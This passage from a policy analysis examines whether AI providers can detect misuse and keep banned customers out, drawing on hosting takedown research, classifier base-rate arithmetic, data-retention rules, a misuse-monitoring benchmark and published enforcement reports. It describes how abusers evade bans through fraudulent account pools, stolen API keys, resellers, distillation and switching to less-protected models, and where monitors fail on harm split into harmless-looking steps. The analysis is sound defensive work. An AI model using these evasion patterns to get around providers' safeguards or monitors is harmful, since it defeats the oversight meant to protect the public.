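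Kiwi Farms survived largely because its owner kept copies of everything, worked hard to restore it and eventually founded his own hosting company. The forum later regained its former level of activity, at least briefly, but it still had trouble staying on the ordinary web in mid-2023. The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether halving the number of posts had protected anyone.

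### Is removal futile?

One reason to think takedowns are futile is that abusers can easily find another server. MaxiDed's merchants had hundreds of legitimate hosts to choose from, and most of what they offered went unsold, so when one server was closed, the customer moved to another. Large operations do more, but they take a great deal of work and the gains last only weeks or months. The 2022 seizures involved police in several countries and prevented at most two or three weeks' worth of attacks. Takedowns also tend to drive out the least committed people and give the others practice. One organisation told Hutchings and colleagues that it ignored phishing sites that would do little damage and soon reappear, preferring to spend its money on stopping criminals from using the stolen passwords.

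Defenders of removal can accept these findings and still object to how critics measure success. Almost half of the booters in the first wave closed for good, and those that returned lost most of their visitors. Several of the people Hutchings and colleagues interviewed wanted takedowns to make a crime more expensive and laborious, and to shorten the time in which victims could reach the site. They did not expect takedowns to end the crime. One police officer said that after a well-publicised arrest and takedown, the owners of similar sites took them offline voluntarily. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by the researchers who studied the 2022 seizures, argues that turning booters from an easy tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would itself be a success.

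These studies are also hard to use for judging an ordinary abuse desk, because they measure what happens when police or carriers add a burst of enforcement to daily takedowns. When spam or attacks return to their old level, those takedowns are already holding that level down by some unknown amount. None of these studies tested what would happen if every abuse desk closed. The closest thing to such a test is the group of pharmacies in Moore and Clayton's data that nobody pursued, which stayed online so long that their owners hardly needed to replace anything.

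The evidence therefore suggests that a single operation is unlikely to have a lasting effect, but it does not show that routine removal is pointless. Premise 4 holds in a weaker form. Displacement is common but incomplete, and the reduction in abuse fades unless providers keep removing people who return. How much providers gain depends on how long abusers take to return and what they lose in the process.

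A banned API customer may be better placed than a booter on both counts. A booter that moves to a new domain name has to find its customers again, and most of the 2022 booters' visitors never followed them. The studio behind the dating apps would not have had that problem, because Anthropic did not control its apps or their users. It could have resumed the same conversations through another account or another company's model.

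## How AI providers detect misuse in prompts and usage

A provider can ban a customer for misuse only after noticing it. Hosting providers mostly leave detection to outsiders, whereas an AI provider has to find misuse in its own customers' prompts and usage records. Premise 5 is that an AI provider can find misuse in time to prevent harm.

There is less evidence on how AI providers detect misuse than on how hosting providers handle abuse. Researchers timed hosting takedowns from the outside, and police seizures gave them the internal records of two hosts. The evidence on AI providers is mainly the companies' own descriptions of their systems, a few figures they have published, and tests on artificial conversations.

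### From a prompt to a ban

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of the process. Misuse classifiers score prompts and outputs during a conversation. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that look for specific kinds of harm, and several can run at once. If one finds signs that a user wants spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how the model answers. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the answer altogether.

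Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud, also filters prompts and outputs in real time. Customers can adjust how strict the filters are, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch them off. Microsoft considers only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

Providers usually keep a record as well. OpenAI, for example, logs API customers' prompts and outputs with the classifiers' results, and normally deletes the logs within 30 days.

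Microsoft scores a customer's pattern of use to decide whether the account is abusive. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, as do signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Another AI model may then check a sample of the flagged material. If the result is too uncertain, an authorised employee may read the material and decide.

Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed the abuse. Unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, the customer can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, much like a web host's ordinary customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells several companies' models through its Bedrock service, describes a similar email enquiry in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

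Anthropic's investigators also look for patterns across accounts. They compare suspicious activity with normal use, check it against outside data on known threats, and watch hacker forums and messaging services. Anthropic publishes some of the results, and in the cases it described in September 2026, it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

Linking accounts is harder when several companies sell the same model. AWS does not share the prompts it retains on Bedrock with the models' makers, and Microsoft doesn't make Azure customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Someone who used Claude both through Bedrock and directly from Anthropic would leave records at two companies, neither of which could read the other's.

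Many API customers run apps with users of their own. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that these customers send a scrambled ID for each user, so that Anthropic can tell which one broke the rules. It also suggests that customers warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders themselves. Sending the IDs is optional, and without them Anthropic can't tell which user is responsible, just as a host can't when its customer is a reseller.

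### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations with a model are abusive, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 99 abusive conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged conversations will be abusive.

More generally,

share of alarms that are real = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of conversations that are abusive, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. When p is this small, f matters much more than c. A perfect catch rate would find only one more abusive conversation, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would spare about 9,000 innocent ones and make one alarm in 11 real.

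A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 840 hours to read them all. A provider can reduce this work by adding a slower, more accurate check that examines only the conversations the first classifier flagged. In the table, this second check catches 95% of the abusive conversations it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Conversations examined | Abusive ones flagged | Innocent ones flagged |
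|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10,000,000 | 99 | 10,000 |
| Second check | 10,099 | 94 | 100 |

The reviewer now has 194 conversations to read, which takes about 16 hours, and almost half of them are abusive. The second check misses five abusive conversations that the first classifier caught. The example understates the reviewer's workload, because the second check will often wrongly flag the same innocent conversations as the first classifier.

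Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a real system for detecting misuse, mainly misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check reads signals inside the model, which adds very little computation because the model has already produced them. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. A stronger classifier then examines the prompt and the answer together.

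In a month of traffic to one Claude model, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. An earlier version had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with almost 24% for the earlier version. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

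A 0.05% error rate is tolerable for refusals, since the customer can usually rephrase the question. It would be far too high for bans, which can stop a business from working. A provider can therefore refuse to answer because of one suspicious exchange, but it needs much better evidence to close an account.

Repeated alarms on one account can supply that evidence. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 customers with 100 conversations each, and the provider reviews only customers with at least three alarms. About 15 innocent customers would reach that number if false alarms were random, but they aren't, since a company that tests other companies' security may set off the classifier every day. The provider may also miss a criminal who needs only one answer and never sets off three alarms.

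### A phishing page and a request for phishing text

A criminal might ask a model to write a phishing email that links to a fake login page. The request and the page are part of the same fraud, but they offer very different opportunities to stop it.

| | Phishing page | Prompt for phishing text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the evidence? | Anyone with the link | The customer and the companies that process the request |
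| When is the harm complete? | It grows as more people enter their details | The provider's part is complete on delivery, before anyone has been deceived |
| Does removal undo it? | No, but it protects later visitors | No, and the customer can go on using the text |

Microsoft has a portal for reporting abuse of its AI services, but the victim of a phishing email can rarely tell which company's model wrote it. Even if the victim guesses correctly, the company may not be able to find the account, because the criminal may have edited the email or sent it more than 30 days after the model wrote it, by which time OpenAI, for example, would normally have deleted the record.

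Outside organisations can help more with images of child sexual abuse, because they can supply the evidence in advance. Anthropic checks images uploaded to its own apps against databases of known material, so it can recognise an image without waiting for a report.

An AI provider that wants to keep harmful text from a customer has to act before the model delivers it, usually within seconds. No human reviewer can work that fast, so software has to make the decision, and its mistakes affect customers immediately.

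For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic blocks some outputs in real time and runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to find attempts that got through. The later classifiers run too late to stop an answer, but they can identify an account to investigate or a weakness to fix. Anthropic also exempts some users from the blocking, which depends on knowing who they are.

### Operations that last for weeks

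A later ban can still interrupt a customer who needs the model continuously, as the dating-app studio did. Continuous need is increasingly common because models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps by running programs and using other software. An attacker who directs an agent to break into a network needs the model until the agent has finished.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several such operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one, the attackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In a third, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of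 a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

If the provider had banned each attacker after 24 hours, it could have stopped about 95% of the three-week operation and 29% of the 34-hour one. The three-hour attack would already have ended. These figures assume that the attackers worked at a steady pace and had no other account or model ready, so they are upper limits.

A suspected Russian espionage group relied on AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware when they did. A ban would leave the existing malware in place but stop the automatic rebuilding, which gives defenders a better chance of catching up.

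Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often it stops an attack partway through. It had between a few hours and several weeks to act in these cases, and a review team that works only on weekdays would miss the shorter attacks.

### Requests that could be innocent

Even a fast and accurate reader can't always tell what a customer intends. Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same help can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or running a click farm that makes advertisers pay for fake visitors.

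The researchers, who work at Anthropic, developed their method for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. Software first summarises each interaction in at most a few hundred words. It then combines hundreds of these summaries into a report on one user, rates the possible harm and points to typical examples. The report might reveal misuse that a single action would not, such as clicking on advertisements thousands of times. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the examples and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

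Anthropic staff compared a sample of the individual summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't mentioned them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

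Sumers and colleagues also compared the software's verdicts on users with those of human reviewers, but published no error rates for this step. The comparison can show only whether the software agreed with the reviewers, who can't be certain of a user's intent either.

Evidence that a customer does real work may not rule out misuse. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, after breaking into both and extorting them. Proof of those payments would have made the attacker look like a legitimate security researcher. Microsoft and AWS both allow customers to explain themselves, which can clear up a misunderstanding but offers little protection against someone who lies well.

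A provider can also limit how much anyone can use a service. Javadi and colleagues noted that in 2020 Microsoft limited how often customers could send requests to its face-recognition service, and Amazon's service would detect no more than 100 faces in an image. Such limits hinder mass surveillance but hardly affect a photo album app, and the provider doesn't have to guess the customer's intent. They are much less effective against an attacker who needs only one useful answer.

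### What zero data retention removes

Providers can detect some harm only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. OpenAI makes the same argument. Its example, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, is a set of requests that each resemble ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

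A provider needs the earlier prompts to find such a pattern. How long it keeps them depends on the service, the model and the customer's contract.

Anthropic normally deletes API customers' prompts and outputs within 30 days. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The rules are stricter for models it calls covered models, whose abilities it considers more dangerous if misused. Its *Covered Models* lists them, and the latest additions, in November 2026, were Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

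| Service | Normally kept to detect misuse | With zero data retention or the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | No content, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, longer if flagged | Classifier results, and content needed to combat misuse or obey the law |
| Anthropic API, covered models | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Temporarily available to eligible customers |
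| Microsoft Azure | Some flagged prompts and outputs, for human review | No storage or human review, though automated checks may continue |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and outputs for up to 30 days | Available to eligible customers until the end of 2026 |

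Under zero data retention, a provider can still check requests in real time and refuse them. But when it receives a tip, it can't look up the customer's past requests or show them to a human reviewer. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results, which may show that an account was flagged several times but not whether the flags were correct. In the base-rate example, a provider without stored conversations couldn't tell which of the 194 flagged conversations were innocent, though about half of them would be.

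Usage records can fill part of the gap. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes software that learns which models an account normally calls, from which addresses and with which programs. A sharp change, which the software can detect without reading any prompts, may mean that someone has stolen the account's credentials. But the software could mistake a customer who has just opened a new office for a thief, and it may miss a customer who signed up to do harm, because that customer's usage may never change.

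Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent AI companies, initially responded to the problem in opposite ways. From June 2026, Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its strongest models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to keep zero data retention.

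OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a planned system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's prompts. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers assessed each interaction separately. Under the new system, the prompts stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software analyzes them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk it finds. OpenAI can act on that signal, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversations.

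OpenAI's documentation now lists this option, but the company can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must give written notice in advance, and it may then store and read content that its classifiers flag.

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's position in September, after banks and other regulated companies objected to retention. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that also leaves the records in the customer's own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for serious misuse. Anthropic still says that checking each interaction and immediately discarding it is not enough.

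In Anthropic's system, the alarms go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This makes sense if the culprit is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key, because the customer is a victim and has a strong reason to act. If the customer is malicious, the alarm warns the abuser, like the spam complaints that some hosts forward to the spammer. The risk is probably small among the large banks that helped design the system, but it would grow if Anthropic offered the same terms to companies it knows less well.

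### How well monitors find harm spread over many steps

Keeping prompts helps only if software can find the pattern in them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this on about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents at work. One part of the test contained 582 harmful tasks, each split into steps that looked harmless by themselves, and 583 innocent tasks for comparison. AI models served as monitors, reading each record as it unfolded and rating how suspicious it was.

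With false alarms limited to 10% of innocent tasks, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. The results were much worse when the researchers also required alarms to be timely, meaning that they came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and before the agent carried out the overall goal. Even the better designs, which judged the agent's actions, raised their first alarm in this period in only 33% to 50% of cases.

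Nearly all the badly timed alarms were too early. An early alarm could still prevent the harm, so the lower figures don't mean that half or more of the attacks would have succeeded. But these alarms often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and a provider that acted on them would have had little evidence to justify a ban. Counting alarms up to four messages earlier as timely raised the share of timely alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points.

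Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the records in which the agent refused the first harmful request, even when judging only the agent's actions. The researchers treat these flags as mistakes, since the agent did nothing wrong. For an abuse team, the flags might be useful, because a refused request can still be evidence of what the customer wants.

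A false alarm rate of 10% would be unworkable on real traffic. Among the 10 million conversations in the earlier example, it would produce about a million false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 10,000 would be real. The researchers note that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, and they warn against taking their results as proof that these monitors are ready for use. One AI model wrote all the agents' actions in the test, and the records can't be used to measure how well monitors detect an attacker who is actively trying to avoid them.

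Premise 5 is therefore strongest for plainly dangerous requests, which software can block before the model answers, and for long operations that a ban can interrupt. It is weak for dual-use requests and for harm spread over many steps, where a provider may notice something odd but be unable to prove anything. The premise is also unusually hard to check, because outsiders cannot search other people's prompts for misuse that an AI provider has missed, whereas Moore and Clayton could search the web for fraudulent sites that the volunteers had missed.

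## What AI providers' enforcement records show

When an AI provider catches a customer misusing its model, it usually closes the account, which achieves little if the customer already has another. Premise 6 is that AI providers can keep banned customers out. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's published reports on their own investigations.

### Banned customers who returned

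In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of a Russian influence operation it called Stop News, apparently the work of a marketing company. It ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, and used OpenAI's models to produce text and an unusual number of images for those sites. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned the operation again after it returned.

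By then, the operators used OpenAI's models mostly for text, including scripts for short news videos, and rarely for images. They made the videos with other companies' tools. Some featured an AI-generated newsreader, and clips of it praising Russia were on TikTok by January 2025, three months after OpenAI's first report, so OpenAI's ban had not stopped the operators from publishing AI-generated material.

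The ban may not explain the drop in images. VIGINUM, a French agency that OpenAI cites, found that AI-generated images became much rarer after OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation. The operators may have stopped using these images because they helped investigators recognise the operation.

Stop News never found much of an audience. In August 2025 its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far their material spreads. It lowered its rating of Stop News from 3 to 2 because researchers had found that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, so the lower rating isn't evidence that the ban worked.

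A banned group can also turn up at another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation called A2Z, which OpenAI had banned the year before. When Anthropic later exposed an operation on its own service, OpenAI linked it to the same people. They may have moved to Anthropic after the ban or used both companies' models all along. Without Anthropic's report, OpenAI might have thought the ban on A2Z was a complete success.

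Users also get around bans on whole countries. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China or Russia, but people in both countries still reach ChatGPT by disguising their location. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that probably did so from China. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar case from Russia.

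The largest known case of operators returning after a ban involved distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic reports that operators it links to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. They had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second.

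At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Banning one account would have cut the campaign's traffic by about 0.03%. Anthropic therefore tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together.

The attribution to Alibaba is Anthropic's own. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. Their statement supports the general accusation but not Anthropic's figures.

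These groups had staff, money and a reason to persist. Providers are unlikely to write about someone who loses an account and gives up, because that doesn't make an interesting case study. The cases therefore show that determined groups can return, but not what proportion of banned customers do.

### Resellers and stolen keys

Illicit AI resellers get their supply by posing as ordinary customers, much as MaxiDed's merchants did. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and replace stolen API keys as they run out. One reseller network can serve several buyers. In the Alibaba case, some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

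An AI reseller can also sell the model's answers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had got them from services that relayed conversations between users and Claude and kept copies. A company that buys conversations this way doesn't need an account to get them, and banning the reseller doesn't recover the copies already sold.

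Buyers also risk being defrauded. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Fraud like this may deter casual buyers even where bans don't.

A stolen API key is easier to replace than a hijacked website. A phisher who loses a hijacked site also loses the page and every link to it, and has to send new emails. A thief who loses an API key loses only access to the model. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that it could resume an attack where it had stopped, and having to get a new account would have delayed it very little.

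If a stolen key works for 24 hours and switching to another takes ten minutes, the thief is active more than 99% of the time. Even if the provider revokes each key after an hour, the thief is active 86% of the time.

Detecting stolen keys faster helps much more when the thief has a limited supply of them. Thirty keys provide a month of access if each lasts a day, but only 30 hours if each lasts an hour. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A provider could have shortened such a campaign by revoking keys sooner, and its customers could have by exposing fewer keys.

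Anthropic has had more success protecting a model that isn't on general sale, which is easier because very few accounts have access to it. A Russian-speaking criminal stole API keys from one AI company, then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) shows that attackers now plan for bans. It describes software that opens accounts automatically, and a China-linked group that used a tool to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a group can carry on with the other companies if one bans it, and each company sees only part of its activity. Google suggests that providers look for the network traffic typical of pooling services, which may reveal many accounts at once.

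### What 832 banned accounts show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Because they added the points instead of multiplying them, someone who had written working malware but not yet used it could still score highly. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

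The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. People asked for less help building malware and more help with work inside a victim's network, such as finding user accounts. The 54 who used Claude to move between machines in a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are giving AI riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

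These percentages could appear whether misuse was rising, falling or unchanged, as the invented numbers in this table show, so the increase is not by itself evidence that bans are failing.

| What happens | Lower-risk accounts banned | Medium- or higher-risk accounts banned | Share at medium or higher | Actual misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 670 | 330 | 33% | – |
| Second half, if bans drive away minor offenders | 260 | 330 | 56% | Falls |
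| Second half, if more serious attackers arrive | 670 | 850 | 56% | Rises |
| Second half, if the provider gets better at finding serious attackers | 670 | 850 | 56% | Unchanged |

Bans could plausibly drive away minor offenders, since takedowns elsewhere on the internet have tended to drive out the least committed people. If bans do this, a successful policy would make the remaining offenders look more dangerous on average.

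The way Anthropic chose the accounts adds to the uncertainty. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify the person's methods, and investigators may record more detail about serious cases. The study also omits attackers whom Anthropic never noticed. Because Anthropic banned everyone in the study, there is no comparison group to show what similar people would have done if they had kept their accounts.

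Counting bans is no better. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in about 20 months, but such totals also depend on how hard a provider looks. Counts of banned accounts are even less informative. Suppose 100 abusers have one account each and the provider catches half of the accounts, for 50 bans. A year later, only 50 abusers remain, but each has four accounts. If the provider still catches half, it will report 100 bans, twice as many, although the number of abusers has halved.

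### What providers gain from a ban

Providers argue that bans do some good even when the offender returns, most directly by interrupting the misuse. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. It says it did so before the sites could build a real audience.

The fake news sites might have stayed obscure even without Anthropic's ban. Stop News had hardly any followers on X even after it resumed using OpenAI's models, and Anthropic itself observes that influence operations often fail to reach real people.

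Interruption should matter more as attackers hand more of their work to AI agents. In its February 2026 issue, Google reported that attackers were using AI to save time on research, deception and malware. In the September and November issues, it turned to attacks in which AI acts more autonomously.

Investigations also produce intelligence that can help people outside the provider. Anthropic could not shut down the dating apps that ran on Claude, but it gave details of their publishers to Apple and Google, which control the app stores. In another case, Google found that criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. It warned the software's maker and may have prevented a large attack. Google did not believe the criminals had used its Gemini model, so banning a Gemini account would not have helped.

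The strongest argument that enforcement has a lasting benefit is that providers use what they learn to improve their safeguards. Guru and colleagues say their analysis led Anthropic to expand its misuse classifiers to cover the behaviour of its highest-risk users. Reports about infected addresses did not lead to similar general improvements at web hosts, but an AI provider runs the model itself, so it can apply what it learns from one customer to all the others almost immediately.

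In one of Anthropic's cases, researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. They gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The case suggests that better safeguards can protect a model when banning a few accounts probably would not, but that they don't prevent attempts on less protected models. Anthropic could have partly prevented the switch by protecting its older model equally well.

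### Switching to other models

A banned customer can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No AI provider then sees the prompts or has an account to ban. Shutting down a rented server might interrupt the work, but the customer could load the same model somewhere else.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which a model's refusal to help made little difference. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

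The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models running on local computers. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, but it found the campaign's hashtag on several websites. The posts reached almost nobody, and the most viewed image OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back for editing help, and a provider can lose this kind of intelligence when it bans someone quickly.

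Some people with easy access to open-weight models still prefer proprietary models they are not allowed to use. The two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write criticism of American AI policy, although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI does not know why. They may have wanted better English or found ChatGPT more convenient.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Both companies could have run their own models without risking a ban, so they presumably thought Claude's answers were worth the trouble. They also saved conversations for training, which gave them another reason to use Claude.

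Criminals also have reason to prefer commercial models, because few can build their own. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but which combined commercial and open-source tools. A service that depends even partly on a commercial provider can still be disrupted if that provider cuts off access.

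How much misuse a ban prevents therefore depends on how useful the replacement model is and how quickly the abuser finds it. If everyone a provider banned switched within a day to a model that let them do 20% less, the bans would prevent about 21% of their misuse over 100 days, compared with 1% if the new model were just as useful.

Losing access to a commercial model will matter little to someone who needs short social media comments, which many models can write, but it may matter a lot to someone who needs an agent to find unknown flaws in software. Commercial models' advantage shrinks if open-weight models improve faster, and distillation can help them do so. Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's answers can acquire some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

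Some operations hardly depend on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. Yet the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the centre's published research was the original work of local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Banning the accounts took away a useful office tool, but it did not remove the employees who made the operation convincing.

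Premise 6 is therefore false for well-organised groups that want to use a model on general sale. Providers can slow these groups down, sometimes push them to a worse model, and keep them away from models with restricted access. Premise 6 may be true of casual offenders, but the published cases don't cover them.

### How to measure the effect of bans

A provider could test how well its bans work by listing every group it banned in a given month, then checking after one, three and six months how many had come back and how active they were. It should count groups instead of accounts, or the Alibaba case alone would dominate the results. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Counting later attempts to register, and how many succeeded, would show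 how well the block worked.

Even then, the provider would find only the returning groups it recognised. A group that changed its habits, as Stop News did, might look like a new customer, and one that moved to a competitor would seem to have quit. Providers would need to compare their records to catch these cases. An independent organisation could do this, so that no company had to give its customers' details to a competitor.

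Black-market prices offer a way to measure the effect of bans that doesn't depend on recognising anyone. If bans make illicit access harder to get, the price of the same amount of use should rise after a large wave of bans. Researchers used MaxiDed's prices to estimate the cost of permission to commit abuse, and similar records could be used to estimate what it costs to keep access despite an AI provider's bans. But prices also rise when demand does, and some sellers don't supply the model they advertise. Researchers would need to follow many sellers over time and check what buyers received.

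To measure the effects of bans, providers need a comparison group. They could randomly choose which groups to ban immediately and which to ban a few weeks later. Deliberately leaving a dangerous attacker active would be indefensible, but a provider with a backlog of minor spam cases has to handle some of them later anyway, so randomizing the order would add almost no harm or work.

The researchers would then have to measure harm outside the provider's service, for example by counting the spam each group posted. A ban almost by definition reduces a group's use of the provider's own model in the short run, so that drop would be little evidence that the ban protected anyone.

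Such an experiment needs many groups. Suppose that 60% of groups return after an ordinary ban and 40% after a ban that also blocks related registrations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 95 groups for each kind of ban. The total of about 190 is more than four times the 40 or so networks OpenAI had reported by October 2025. The experiment would probably have to involve several providers or focus on common offences such as spam and fraud.

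None of these measures shows how much misuse a provider misses. Comparing two independent sources is one way to estimate it. If classifiers detect 200 abusive groups, outside tips identify 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the classifiers have found 40% of the groups known from tips. If they find the same proportion of all groups, there are about 500 in total. The true number would be higher if both methods tended to find the same conspicuous groups.

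Outside auditors could check that estimate by examining accounts the provider had not banned. Misuse is too rare for a simple random sample to work. If 100 of 10 million conversations are abusive, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. Auditors would have to oversample accounts that had raised some suspicion and adjust the results accordingly. They would also need to see the evidence behind the bans, since a provider could otherwise count wrongful bans as successes.

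## Customer identity checks and cloud compute

A banned customer who switches to an open-weight model still needs processors to run it. A home computer can handle a small model, but larger ones need expensive AI chips, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. That company may then be the only business able to notice misuse, but it usually doesn't read its customers' work.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving cloud companies a formal role in overseeing AI. The companies would keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check that these customers are doing what they claim, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal concerns the few customers who can build the most advanced models. Fraud and hacking usually need far less computing power, so how much misuse a cloud company can notice depends on what the customer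 does with the chips.

### What the cloud company can see

| | Model served by the cloud company | Open-weight model on rented chips | Training a model on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and sign-up details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
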